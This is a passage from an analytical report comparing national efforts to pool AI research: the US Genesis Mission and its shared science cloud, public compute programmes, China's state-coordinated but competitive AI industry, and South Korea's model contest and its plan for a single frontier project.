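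The US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories and 28 user facilities already shared a fast network, but researchers faced dozens of different login systems and interfaces, according to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026). The American Science Cloud addresses this by giving them a common identity and common ways to request data and machine time. Researchers can run AI jobs at the site where an instrument or simulation produces the data, so Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* describes the system as one that "federates rather than centralizes".

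The engineers first tackled single sign-on, in which a user's own university or company confirms the user's identity and the other sites accept that confirmation. Gina Tourassi, who leads the project at Oak Ridge, told FedScoop (*Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, 2026) that this had been an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. Each site had to agree to trust logins it did not control.

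The other main component is the Model Access Gateway, which lets scientists use commercial frontier models without buying access themselves. American Science Cloud's *GM getting started* explains that projects, not individuals, receive tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and machine time. The gateway does not give companies access to one another's chips, code or unpublished methods.

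It also depends on which companies the government will work with. Anthropic was one of the first companies to join, but its name had disappeared from the Mission's list of industry collaborators by March 2026, during its dispute with the Department of War, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*.

Officials demonstrated the platform in Washington on 22 July, a month before the deadline. After several delays, the audience saw a recorded video, which disappointed some attendees. FedScoop described the system as still in progress. In September, the American Science Cloud was open only to teams that had small first-phase awards and officials' approval to use the gateway.

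The Department of Energy has larger plans. Its *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes a system that could train scientific models with up to a trillion parameters and run on open and classified networks. In April 2026 these capabilities were still aims.

The data work is also unfinished. In November 2026, Gil told FedScoop (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*) that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to a common standard but a huge amount of work remained. A file that anyone can download may still lack the labels and context that an AI model needs.

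### Awards, credits and appropriations

The Department of Energy announced 278 research awards on the day of the demonstration. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by non-profit organisations. In all, 342 institutions were taking part. Most teams received first-phase awards, which the department had advertised as $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work. The largest award was $60 million over three years for AI in nuclear energy.

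On 8 October the department added 12 larger second-phase projects worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six small ones. That brought the first year's total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The projects apply AI to scientific problems such as enzyme design and particle physics, and none of the 12 aims to build a more capable general-purpose model.

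The sums announced for the Mission as a whole are much larger, but they are hard to add up because they measure different things.

| Sum | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | Research awards, data and facilities from more than 15 federal agencies | Agencies' commitments, July 2026 |
| $2.5 billion | Compute, model access, tokens and other help from industry | Partners' commitments by November 2026, up from more than $800 million in July from the Mission's consortium |
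| $1.2 billion | The Department of Energy's AI and quantum office | White House request that both chambers of Congress rejected |
| About $468 million | Genesis work in three Department of Energy offices | Limit in a Senate draft, November 2026 |

The White House did not separate new money from existing programmes in its $5 billion figure. Much of the industry figure is services, so its size depends on the prices companies put on them. A laboratory cannot use credits for one company's cloud to hire a biologist or repair an instrument.

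Gil said in November that funding was limiting the Mission, but he denied reports that his office was taking money from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If any money did come from other projects, the lost research would have to count against the Mission's results.

Some arrangements give scientists more compute, whereas a common login only makes existing compute easier to use. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*, Tourassi said that Oak Ridge was leasing its new Lux supercomputer instead of buying it. The laboratory operates the machine and supplies the building, power and cooling.

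### Aires Tide and other claims of speed

The boldest claim of speed so far concerns Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency, designed it with AI and supercomputers and made it with industrial 3D printing. In May 2026 scientists twice dropped it from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah. NNSA (2026) called it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform and said that development had been seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than "traditional manufacturing".

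NNSA made this comparison itself, without naming an earlier vehicle as the baseline or giving the cost or start date in its announcement. If the team took six months, a sevenfold gain would mean the traditional method took three and a half years. But part of the difference could come from an easier task, because Aires Tide only had to work as a proof of concept, while an earlier vehicle might have had to meet the standards for military service.

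Even an accurate figure would not measure the effect of pooling. The three weapons laboratories and the Kansas City plant that made Aires Tide had worked together for decades, and the supercomputers they used, Venado and El Capitan, already belonged to two of the laboratories. The flights took place two months before officials demonstrated the shared platform. To isolate the platform's contribution, NNSA would have to compare the project with a similar one that had the same AI tools and printers but no shared access.

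Evidence since September has the same weakness. In MeriTalk's October article *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at Oak Ridge, said that improving some scientific software now took days instead of the months or years it could have taken before. His team had connected AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and improves variations of a program, to the Frontier supercomputer. This was his own estimate, and experts still have to test the new code before anyone can use it. Any laboratory with access to AlphaEvolve could try this without joining a national programme.

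Other figures are researchers' goals. One of the October awards went to a Fermilab project that aims to cut the time needed to design specialised chips from months to minutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). Northeastern University hopes an automated assistant will save hundreds of hours a year at a facility that produces rare isotopes.

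Better evidence may come from the nine-month projects, the first of which should finish in spring 2027. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* warned applicants that grand promises without numerical baselines would not win. If teams recorded how long a task took before they used AI, outsiders could compare that with how long it took afterwards. They would also need to know what the teams could have done with the same AI models on their own computers.

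The Mission's overall goal will be much harder to check. Gil wants to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on research each year, which would take growth of about 7% a year. But he and the laboratory directors declined to define success by any single outcome, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The order requires an annual report to the president on measurable scientific advances, with the first due by 24 November 2026, but does not require anyone to publish it.

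### Public compute beside a frontier cluster

Other public programmes focus on giving more people access to AI chips. The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. The pilot gives researchers time on existing public machines instead of building a new supercomputer. It also passes on contributions from companies, including $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and $30 million in computing and software from Nvidia. A federal task force had proposed a permanent version costing $2.6 billion over six years.

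Britain built new machines for its AI Research Resource. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. A smaller one in Cambridge, Dawn, uses Intel chips.

The European Union's AI factories offer access to public supercomputers and technical help, mainly to researchers and small companies. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites. It had also proposed building up to five much larger AI gigafactories, partly with private investment, to train very large models.

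| Programme | Capacity | Main users | How they get time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Shares of existing machines, plus cloud credits | University researchers and teachers | Short proposals that reviewers assess |
| British AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI with 5,448 chips; Dawn with about 1,000 | Researchers, small companies and the government's AI Security Institute | Competitive calls, with priority access for the institute |
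| European AI factories | 19 sites; the largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips | Researchers, start-ups and small companies | Quick access for small trials, expert review for large requests |
| European AI gigafactories | About 100,000 chips each, as planned in 2025 | Companies and researchers training large models | Undecided when the EU proposed them |
| xAI's Colossus, for comparison | About 200,000 chips by mid-2025 | xAI | The company decides |

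Isambard-AI has less than 3% as many chips as Colossus had in mid-2025, and companies have since built larger sites. Chip counts are only a rough guide to computing power because newer chips are faster, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

The need to share widens the gap. Meta used about 31 million hours of Nvidia H100 time in 2024 to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Isambard-AI has chips of the same generation, so the whole machine would need nearly eight months to do the same work, with no time for any other user. The European AI factories class a request for more than 50,000 chip-hours as large-scale, but Meta's training run used over 600 times that amount.

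These programmes can still speed up their users' work. A biologist who had no AI chips may finish a study months earlier after receiving a few thousand hours of machine time. But this is weak evidence about whether a merged frontier laboratory would develop better models sooner, because these users start with far less compute than such a laboratory and usually have different goals. South Korea's programme is closer to a test, because it lends chips to teams competing to build a national model.

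Larger public machines could eventually narrow the gap. In October 2025 the Department of Energy, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, a planned supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. It could train a very large model if one team had most of the machine for several months, but the department would then have to make hundreds of other projects wait or buy a second machine for them.

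## Has China merged its AI research?

China has not merged its AI laboratories. The government plans much of the country's computing network and finances chipmakers, and since October 2026 it has had a state-owned company for pooling national data. But separate companies train China's strongest models, and they compete fiercely for customers and researchers. The state coordinates chipmaking much more closely than model development.

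The idea that China has a single AI programme comes in large part from a 2017 government plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, writes that Washington has largely treated China's later progress as the result of deliberate industrial policy, but thinks market forces have driven it as much as state direction.

### The new whole-nation system

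Chinese officials call their approach to strategic technology the "new whole-nation system". Under the old system, in the 1960s, the state concentrated scientists, factories and money on nuclear weapons, missiles and China's first satellite, and owned every organisation involved. The new system still concentrates effort on a few goals but relies on companies, many of them private, for much of the work. Party leaders adopted guidelines for it in 2022, mainly for technologies that China has to buy from abroad, such as advanced chips.

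In 2023 the Communist Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission to direct this work. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads the commission, which ranks above the ministries. It can set priorities and tell ministries, state laboratories and state-owned companies to cooperate on them. It does not manage private AI developers, although the Party has many ways to pressure them. The commission publishes little about its work, so outsiders cannot tell how often it intervenes.

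The Chinese government has tried to divide up AI research before. In 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology gave Baidu the lead on self-driving cars, Alibaba on city management, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech. This division did not extend to large language models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, all four companies built rival general-purpose models, and so did start-ups founded after the ministry assigned these roles.

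### State laboratories, public funds and the computing network

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) sums up the division of labour with the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The government also has some laboratories of its own. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory founded in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry, was an early leader. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, publishes the open-weight InternLM models. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs a supercomputer with Huawei's AI chips and worked with the company in 2021 on a Chinese language model of up to 200 billion parameters.

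The three laboratories remain separate, and none of them built China's leading general-purpose models of 2025 or 2026. China's private laboratories are a useful comparison because they face the same export controls and recruit from the same universities. The state laboratories started early, but they have other duties, including basic research and shared software, and they lost people to the private sector. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao project, is a founder of the AI company Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on Wu Dao, later founded Moonshot. The Beijing academy may have sped up Chinese AI mostly by training people who then competed with each other.

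Public money reaches many companies. The central government set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025, and cities and provinces have their own. These funds generally buy minority stakes.

The computing network is more centralised, at least in its planning. Under the East Data, West Computing project, launched in 2022, the government has steered new data centres towards western provinces with cheap land and electricity. *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*, an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a national platform that monitors computing power across the country and lists more than 2,000 computing products for developers. It also reports that the city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has taken on 75,000 petaflops of work from Beijing, about 40% of its operating capacity, and supports model training for ByteDance, DeepSeek and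 Baidu.

Some rival developers rent computing power in the same city, on infrastructure that the state helped to plan. They still run separate jobs, which is much easier than training one model across distant sites. The network may make chips cheaper to run or easier to find, but it does not give DeepSeek's researchers access to ByteDance's experiments.

### The National Data Group

The National Data Group opened on 20 October 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city south-west of Beijing. *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团* (Stokols, 2026) gives its registered capital as 30 billion yuan, or just over $4 billion. SASAC, the state body that manages central government companies, holds 20%. China's three large telecom operators hold 15% each, its two main power-grid companies 12.5% each, and Xiong'an's development company 10%. These shareholders are all state-owned companies or agencies, so the group belongs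 to the state.

The group will develop and combine national data, help regions and industries exchange it, and supply datasets for training AI. The National Data Administration, a government agency founded in 2023, will continue to make policy while the group runs the commercial operations, according to Yicai Global's *China Forms Data Resource Development Firm in Xiong’an New Area* (2026). The Chinese technology site ITHome, in *全新央企国家数据集团在雄安新区成立*, expects the group to schedule computing power and operate data that public bodies have authorised it to use.

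The Russian-language report *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ и управления национальными данными* (2026) noted that when the group opened, it had not announced specific projects or how companies would get access to its data. If every developer can buy the same data at the same price, the group will pool one input and leave competition between developers intact. If officials give the best data to a few chosen companies, the group could push the industry towards consolidation.

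Earlier efforts to trade data were disappointing. Stokols says a manager at China's first data exchange, which opened in Guizhou in 2015, predicted trading of 10 billion yuan. By 2019 the exchange was handling about 5 million yuan a year. Companies worried about giving away trade secrets and attracting regulators' attention, and they could already sell data to each other under ordinary contracts. The new group has more money and better connections to the telecom and energy companies, but it may run into the same reluctance. It also has to work alongside more than 100 existing data groups, most of them local.

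Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many claims about China's advantages in AI mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. The National Data Group is so far an ambition. A large collection of electricity or telephone records might help a company forecast power demand or detect fraud, but it wouldn't necessarily help anyone train a better general-purpose model.

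### Competition between developers

Chinese developers often undercut one another on price. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price it charged business customers for its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, Lin writes. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. Companies also hire away each other's researchers, sometimes for millions of dollars. This spreads some know-how between laboratories but also breaks up teams.

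Local governments add to the rivalry. Lin counts more than 30 provincial governments backing their own preferred AI companies, sometimes in other provinces. Beijing-based Zhipu, for example, raised money in March 2025 from funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Anhui province's AI plan justifies its investments by citing competition with other regions and doesn't mention the central government's strategic directives. State money therefore pays for some of the duplication that a single national programme would try to remove.

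New companies have repeatedly joined China's leading AI companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Private investors have financed much of this growth. The model developers Zhipu and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

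Other Chinese AI companies have closed or stopped training the largest models. The start-up 01.AI stopped in early 2025 and set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba. The market research firm TrendForce reported in 2024 that nearly 80,000 Chinese AI companies had stopped operating, but that total must include many businesses with little connection to AI research. A Chinese government website later put the number of AI companies in China at about 5,100.

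More mergers may happen for commercial reasons. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence counts over 1,100 Chinese language models and expects the industry to stay unprofitable until 2030, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. He thinks the industry needs more consolidation and steadier prices to become profitable, but fewer companies would not necessarily make faster progress.

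### Who built the leading models

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one capability index. By the end of 2025, four Chinese models from three companies had almost the same score on it.

| Model | Released | Developer | Index score | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | Alibaba | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Alibaba | 145.3 | 139.8–153.2 |
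| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Moonshot | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | DeepSeek | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, for comparison | November 2025 | Google DeepMind | 154.0 | 151.5–159.4 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the Chinese models means little. The leading model changed repeatedly in 2026, partly depending on the test. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model that British government researchers had tested on hacking tasks, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat it in July. In September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the top Chinese model on LiveBench, a broad set of tests. By late November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led its Chinese rivals on an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

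These developers have received different kinds of public support. Zhipu has the closest ties to the state, through its investors and Tsinghua University, a public university that Epoch AI lists as co-developer of some GLM models. Moonshot has relied mostly on private investors, including its competitor Alibaba, a listed company that can pay for its own research. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and the company became famous worldwide before it took any large state investment.

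All four have probably gained from public universities, and some from planned data centres and cheap electricity. There is no reliable total for this support. But the state did not bring them under one authority or pick DeepSeek or Moonshot in advance as national champions.

### How far behind the American frontier?

The most useful measure of China's research speed is how far its models lag behind the best American ones. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

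Progress was unsteady, which the averages do not show. The best Chinese score hardly moved from July to December 2025, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. OpenAI's o3 had passed that Chinese score in April, so the lag grew from about four months in July to roughly eight by mid-December. These figures are approximate because the scores are uncertain.

The gap seemed smaller in early 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones between January and May. That comparison includes open-weight models from any country, but Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones.

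The UK's AI Security Institute measures AI models' cyber skills, such as finding software flaws and breaking into simulated company networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warns against applying these results to other abilities.

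Estimates of how far behind a model is can differ even for the same model. AISI found that V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier on short cyber tasks but did worse on long simulated attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a wider set of tests and put V4-Pro about eight months behind.

The gap between Chinese and American models appeared to be growing again in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Part of that difference came from a recent change to the index, which added tests where Chinese models do worse.

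Other reports from the same year describe the two countries as almost equal. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index. In the autumn, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 3% from LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. These small gaps are consistent with a lag of several months, because the last few points on a test take the longest to gain.

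In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the estimated lag also depends on how it is calculated. A Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one, so researchers can compare it with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a line drawn through all the American scores. Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, scored 145.1 on Epoch AI's figures, between a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March (144.0) and o3 from 16 April (146.8). Its lag was therefore about seven months whichever of the two it is compared with. If no American company had released a better model between March and GPT-5 in August, the lag could have been anything from three months to more than seven, depending on the method.

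### What else affects the lag

Export controls make it hard to work out how much Chinese policy has affected the lag. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI used about 16 times as much for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. A seven-month lag with so much less computing power could mean that the research is very efficient, or that following a leader takes less computing power than leading.

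Chinese companies have got round some of the controls by renting chips in other Asian countries. After the US government tightened its rules, Zhipu delayed its releases because it had lost access to computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. If the gap widens in 2027, lost access to computing power would be a more obvious cause than any change in how China organises its research.

Developers can also learn from American models through distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3 and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

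Kimi K3's uneven results are consistent with the accusation. It scored 32% in a joint British and American test of how well models exploit software flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model that had learned largely from Claude's public answers might do well on general tests and badly on this one. But a model that had received less cyber training would show a similar pattern.

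Chinese laboratories learn from each other too. Moonshot based the architecture of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3, whose design and weights DeepSeek had published. This gave Moonshot some of what it would have gained from a merger, and other companies around the world could use the same work.

State policy should help Chinese AI developers by providing cheap power and a steady supply of graduates, but pressure to use Chinese chips can slow them down. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that technical problems had forced the company to go back to Nvidia's. The report relied on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, support for Chinese chipmakers delayed DeepSeek's work.

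### The coordinated chip effort

Chipmaking is closer to the popular image of a Chinese national project. The main state chip fund, now in its third round, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024. According to Yu, officials also create demand for Chinese AI chips through purchasing rules, tax breaks and informal advice to state-linked data centres.

China still has several rival chip designers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and Biren. Chinese organisations appear to coordinate most closely on manufacturing equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Huawei was coordinating a network of companies and state research institutes to build a lithography machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light. Factories need such machines to print the finest patterns on chips efficiently, and the only commercial supplier, the Dutch company ASML, cannot sell them to China. Reuters'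 unnamed sources compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and said managers isolated teams from each other to keep the work secret.

Those sources said a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. It could produce the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Either date would be fast, since ASML took about 18 years to get from a prototype to commercial chips, but the Chinese team included former ASML employees and already knew that the technology worked.

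The wider effort has produced usable chips. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor that the partly state-owned manufacturer SMIC had made without extreme ultraviolet machines. Huawei also makes up for weaker AI chips by connecting more of them. Its 2025 CloudMatrix system joined 384 chips and could do more calculations per second than Nvidia's 72-chip system of the time, but used about four times as much electricity.

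A planned 100-billion-yuan-plus chip factory in Wuhan collapsed without producing commercial chips. Prosecutors have also pursued former managers of the state chip fund for corruption. Imported chips still dominate the most demanding AI work, according to Yu. DeepSeek is now adapting its software to Huawei's chips, but Zhipu's reported delays suggest that domestic suppliers could not quickly replace the foreign computing power it had lost.

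## Does pooling help countries that are behind the frontier?

A country behind the frontier has a stronger reason to pool its resources than the United States does, because it may have no company that can afford a competitive training run alone. It could instead download an open-weight model that someone else has paid to train. South Korea is the most useful case because its government ran a contest between developers for a year and then decided to concentrate chips and money on one much larger project.

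### Korea's contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a national project in June 2025 to develop AI foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses. The project aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. In August the ministry chose five consortia, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the game company subsidiary NC AI and the start-up Upstage. They were to share 200 billion won (about $145 million) in government support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*.

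The contest pooled some resources from the start. The ministry planned to buy about 10 billion won of datasets for all the teams, including records from the National Archives and the statistics office, and to supply another 20 billion won of broadcast video. It lent chips to three of the teams and hired the other two, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, as chip suppliers. But each consortium trained its own model and competed to eliminate the others.

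The ministry scored the models out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests), 35 for a panel of experts and 25 for users. In January 2026 LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, and the ministry dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver fell short on originality because it had used open-source encoders, the components that convert images and sound into a form the model can process, while the rules required teams to train their models from newly initialised weights. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* explains that the ministry wanted models free of outside licensing restrictions. This is a reasonable aim for a government worried about dependence, but it slows development because teams have to rebuild parts they could have downloaded.

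Three teams were left, one fewer than planned, so the ministry recruited Motif Technologies, a company with a small research staff, as a replacement.

### How the top benchmark score lost

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three. Yet on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, Motif had by far the best score of the four (Asia Business Daily, 2026). The best American score that month was 63, for Anthropic's Claude Opus (Money Today, *National Representative AI Second Selection*, 2026).

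| Team | Index score | Share of the best American score | Ministry's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 75% | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | 59% | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 56% | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 49% | Advanced |

The scoring weights help explain the result. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, and tests by a Korean public agency counted for another 15, according to 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. If the ministry converted index scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four points and its lead over Upstage only two and a half. The best and worst teams differed by five points on user scores alone.

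The ministry did not publish each team's marks. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had scored lower on usability and that no single category had decided the outcome, but Money Today thought the user evaluation had mattered most. Some people in the industry suspected that one team had tuned its model to the index, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation.

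Judging usability makes sense if the aim is a model for public offices and factories. It fits less well with a target of 95% of frontier performance, and the contest removed the team closest to that target. The ministry said meeting the target would have required a score above 57. Measured against Claude Opus alone, the required score would have been about 60.

The target was also harder than it sounds. If the best score *F* rises by *r* points a month, a model that reaches 95% of it can be at most

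*L* = 0.05*F*/*r*

months behind. With *F* at 63 and, for illustration, *r* at 1.5, *L* is about two months. Motif's gap of 16 points would be nearly 11 months at that rate. China's much larger industry had trailed the United States by an average of seven months in Epoch AI's figures, so Korea had in effect asked its companies to get closer to the frontier than China had.

### From five teams to one project

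Ministry officials began planning a larger project in April 2026, after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, and took it to the budget authorities in May. In May and June they consulted about ten experts from AI companies, who agreed that Korea needed investment on an entirely different scale, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a plan for more than 3.5 trillion won. The government's budget proposal in September raised this to 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion.

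Most of the money is for chips. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) reported that the proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data. The proposal also included 25 billion won to train AI specialists. The government would buy equity instead of awarding a grant, so that the public could share in any returns, and companies would have to match its investment with private money.

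Ryu said one option was a special purpose company, a business set up for a single project, with several developers as possible shareholders. Such a company could merge the developers' research teams, or do little more than own chips for them to share. Bae suggested the latter when he told parliament that the contest and the new project were both close to being chip-support schemes, according to *배경훈 "독파모와 프론티어 AI, 별개 사업 아냐"…'AI 대장동' 정면 반박* (김, 2026).

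The ministry wanted to concentrate resources mainly because each round of the contest took months and the chips were divided among several teams until the last round. In The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, Ryu said he had asked the companies whether they could catch up if the government simply gave each of them more chips. They answered that competing at the frontier would take something like the new project. Their opinion is informed, but they had a stake in the answer because they could expect to compete for the money.

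Ryu also lowered the goal. In an interview published by 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, he said it was unrealistic to compete on equal terms with America's richest companies, but that Korea could aim for a model close to China's best open ones. Three weeks later, Bae was more ambitious, telling parliament that Korea would prepare a model capable of dealing with Mythos, though he accepted that resources alone would not produce one. He expected it to have two trillion to ten trillion parameters, compared with 300 billion to one trillion for models in the contest.

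Neither man thought the contest was a mistake. Ryu said Korea had been very short of chips in 2025, few of its companies were then trying to build their own models, and the competition had helped a Korean model reach third place in the Artificial Analysis rankings. He admitted that losing had stigmatised some companies but thought harsh selection was unavoidable when resources were so scarce. The contest would continue to its final round, and the two winners could then join the frontier project or adapt their models for particular industries.

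### Objections to the change

Motif's elimination had raised doubts about fairness. 조, a journalist at the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, reported that some observers saw the dispute as one reason for the change of plan. Bae told parliament on 23 October that officials had at first intended to give the new project to the two winners of the contest. They chose an open call for applications instead because a jump from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, according to 이 (2026), in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*.

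That did not satisfy Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party. He calculated that government and private money together would create a company with 16 trillion won of capital, and asked whether this would give whoever controlled it a monopoly privilege. In November he objected that the government had moved the project from the ordinary budget to a new Future Response Fund, where he said it could escape parliamentary control (세계일보's *‘미래기금 여유자금’ 104조 놓고 “빚투” “재정안정화”* (2026)).

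In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (The Korea Times), two academics were more worried about duplication. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expected companies and public bodies to prefer a successful frontier model to the contest's winners, which would leave little reason to run both programmes. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against paying twice for the same data and thought upgrading existing models might be faster than starting again. Choi also wanted a clearer goal, because the frontier will have moved by the time anyone reaches today's level.

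The companies faced changing rules as well. The original plan promised each of the two winners 1,000 chips for all of 2027. Ryu said in October that the plan remained in place, but the ministry had requested no separate chip budget for the contest, and he was still considering whether the support should take another form. When critics complained of confusion, he replied that the application guidelines had always allowed the government to adjust or suspend support. The guidelines may protect the ministry legally, but companies will probably invest less in a future contest if they expect the prize to change.

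The fairness and speed objections conflict. Giving the project to the contest's winners would have been quick and would have used what they had learned. An open call gives Motif, Naver and others another chance, but it requires another selection, which takes time.

### The budget and the selection

President Lee Jae Myung confirmed the 4.7 trillion won in his budget speech on 2 November, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026). The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reported that the ministry received 9.4 trillion won for AI, the same as in the September proposal, including 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent. The published figures did not list the frontier project separately, and SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* noted that the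 ministry had released only about two pages of outline. But the September amounts for chips, data and talent add up to 4.675 trillion won, close to the final 4.6 trillion, so parliament probably left the project largely intact.

The selection criteria are less clear. The ministry had intended to outline them in October, yet on 23 October Bae said that officials were still discussing whether to use a special purpose company and how large the public stake should be. Neither The Korea Times nor SBS mentioned any criteria in its account of the final budget. Officials had stated a few conditions by then:

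- Single companies, consortia and special purpose companies may all apply.
- Applicants have to bring private investment to match the state's.
- The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the financing, because the government is buying equity.
- Start-ups and companies from outside the contest should have a fair chance, though its two winners may get some priority.

The ministry planned to invite applications once the budget had passed and choose a winner around February 2027, with development starting in March.

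### What Korea can show about speed

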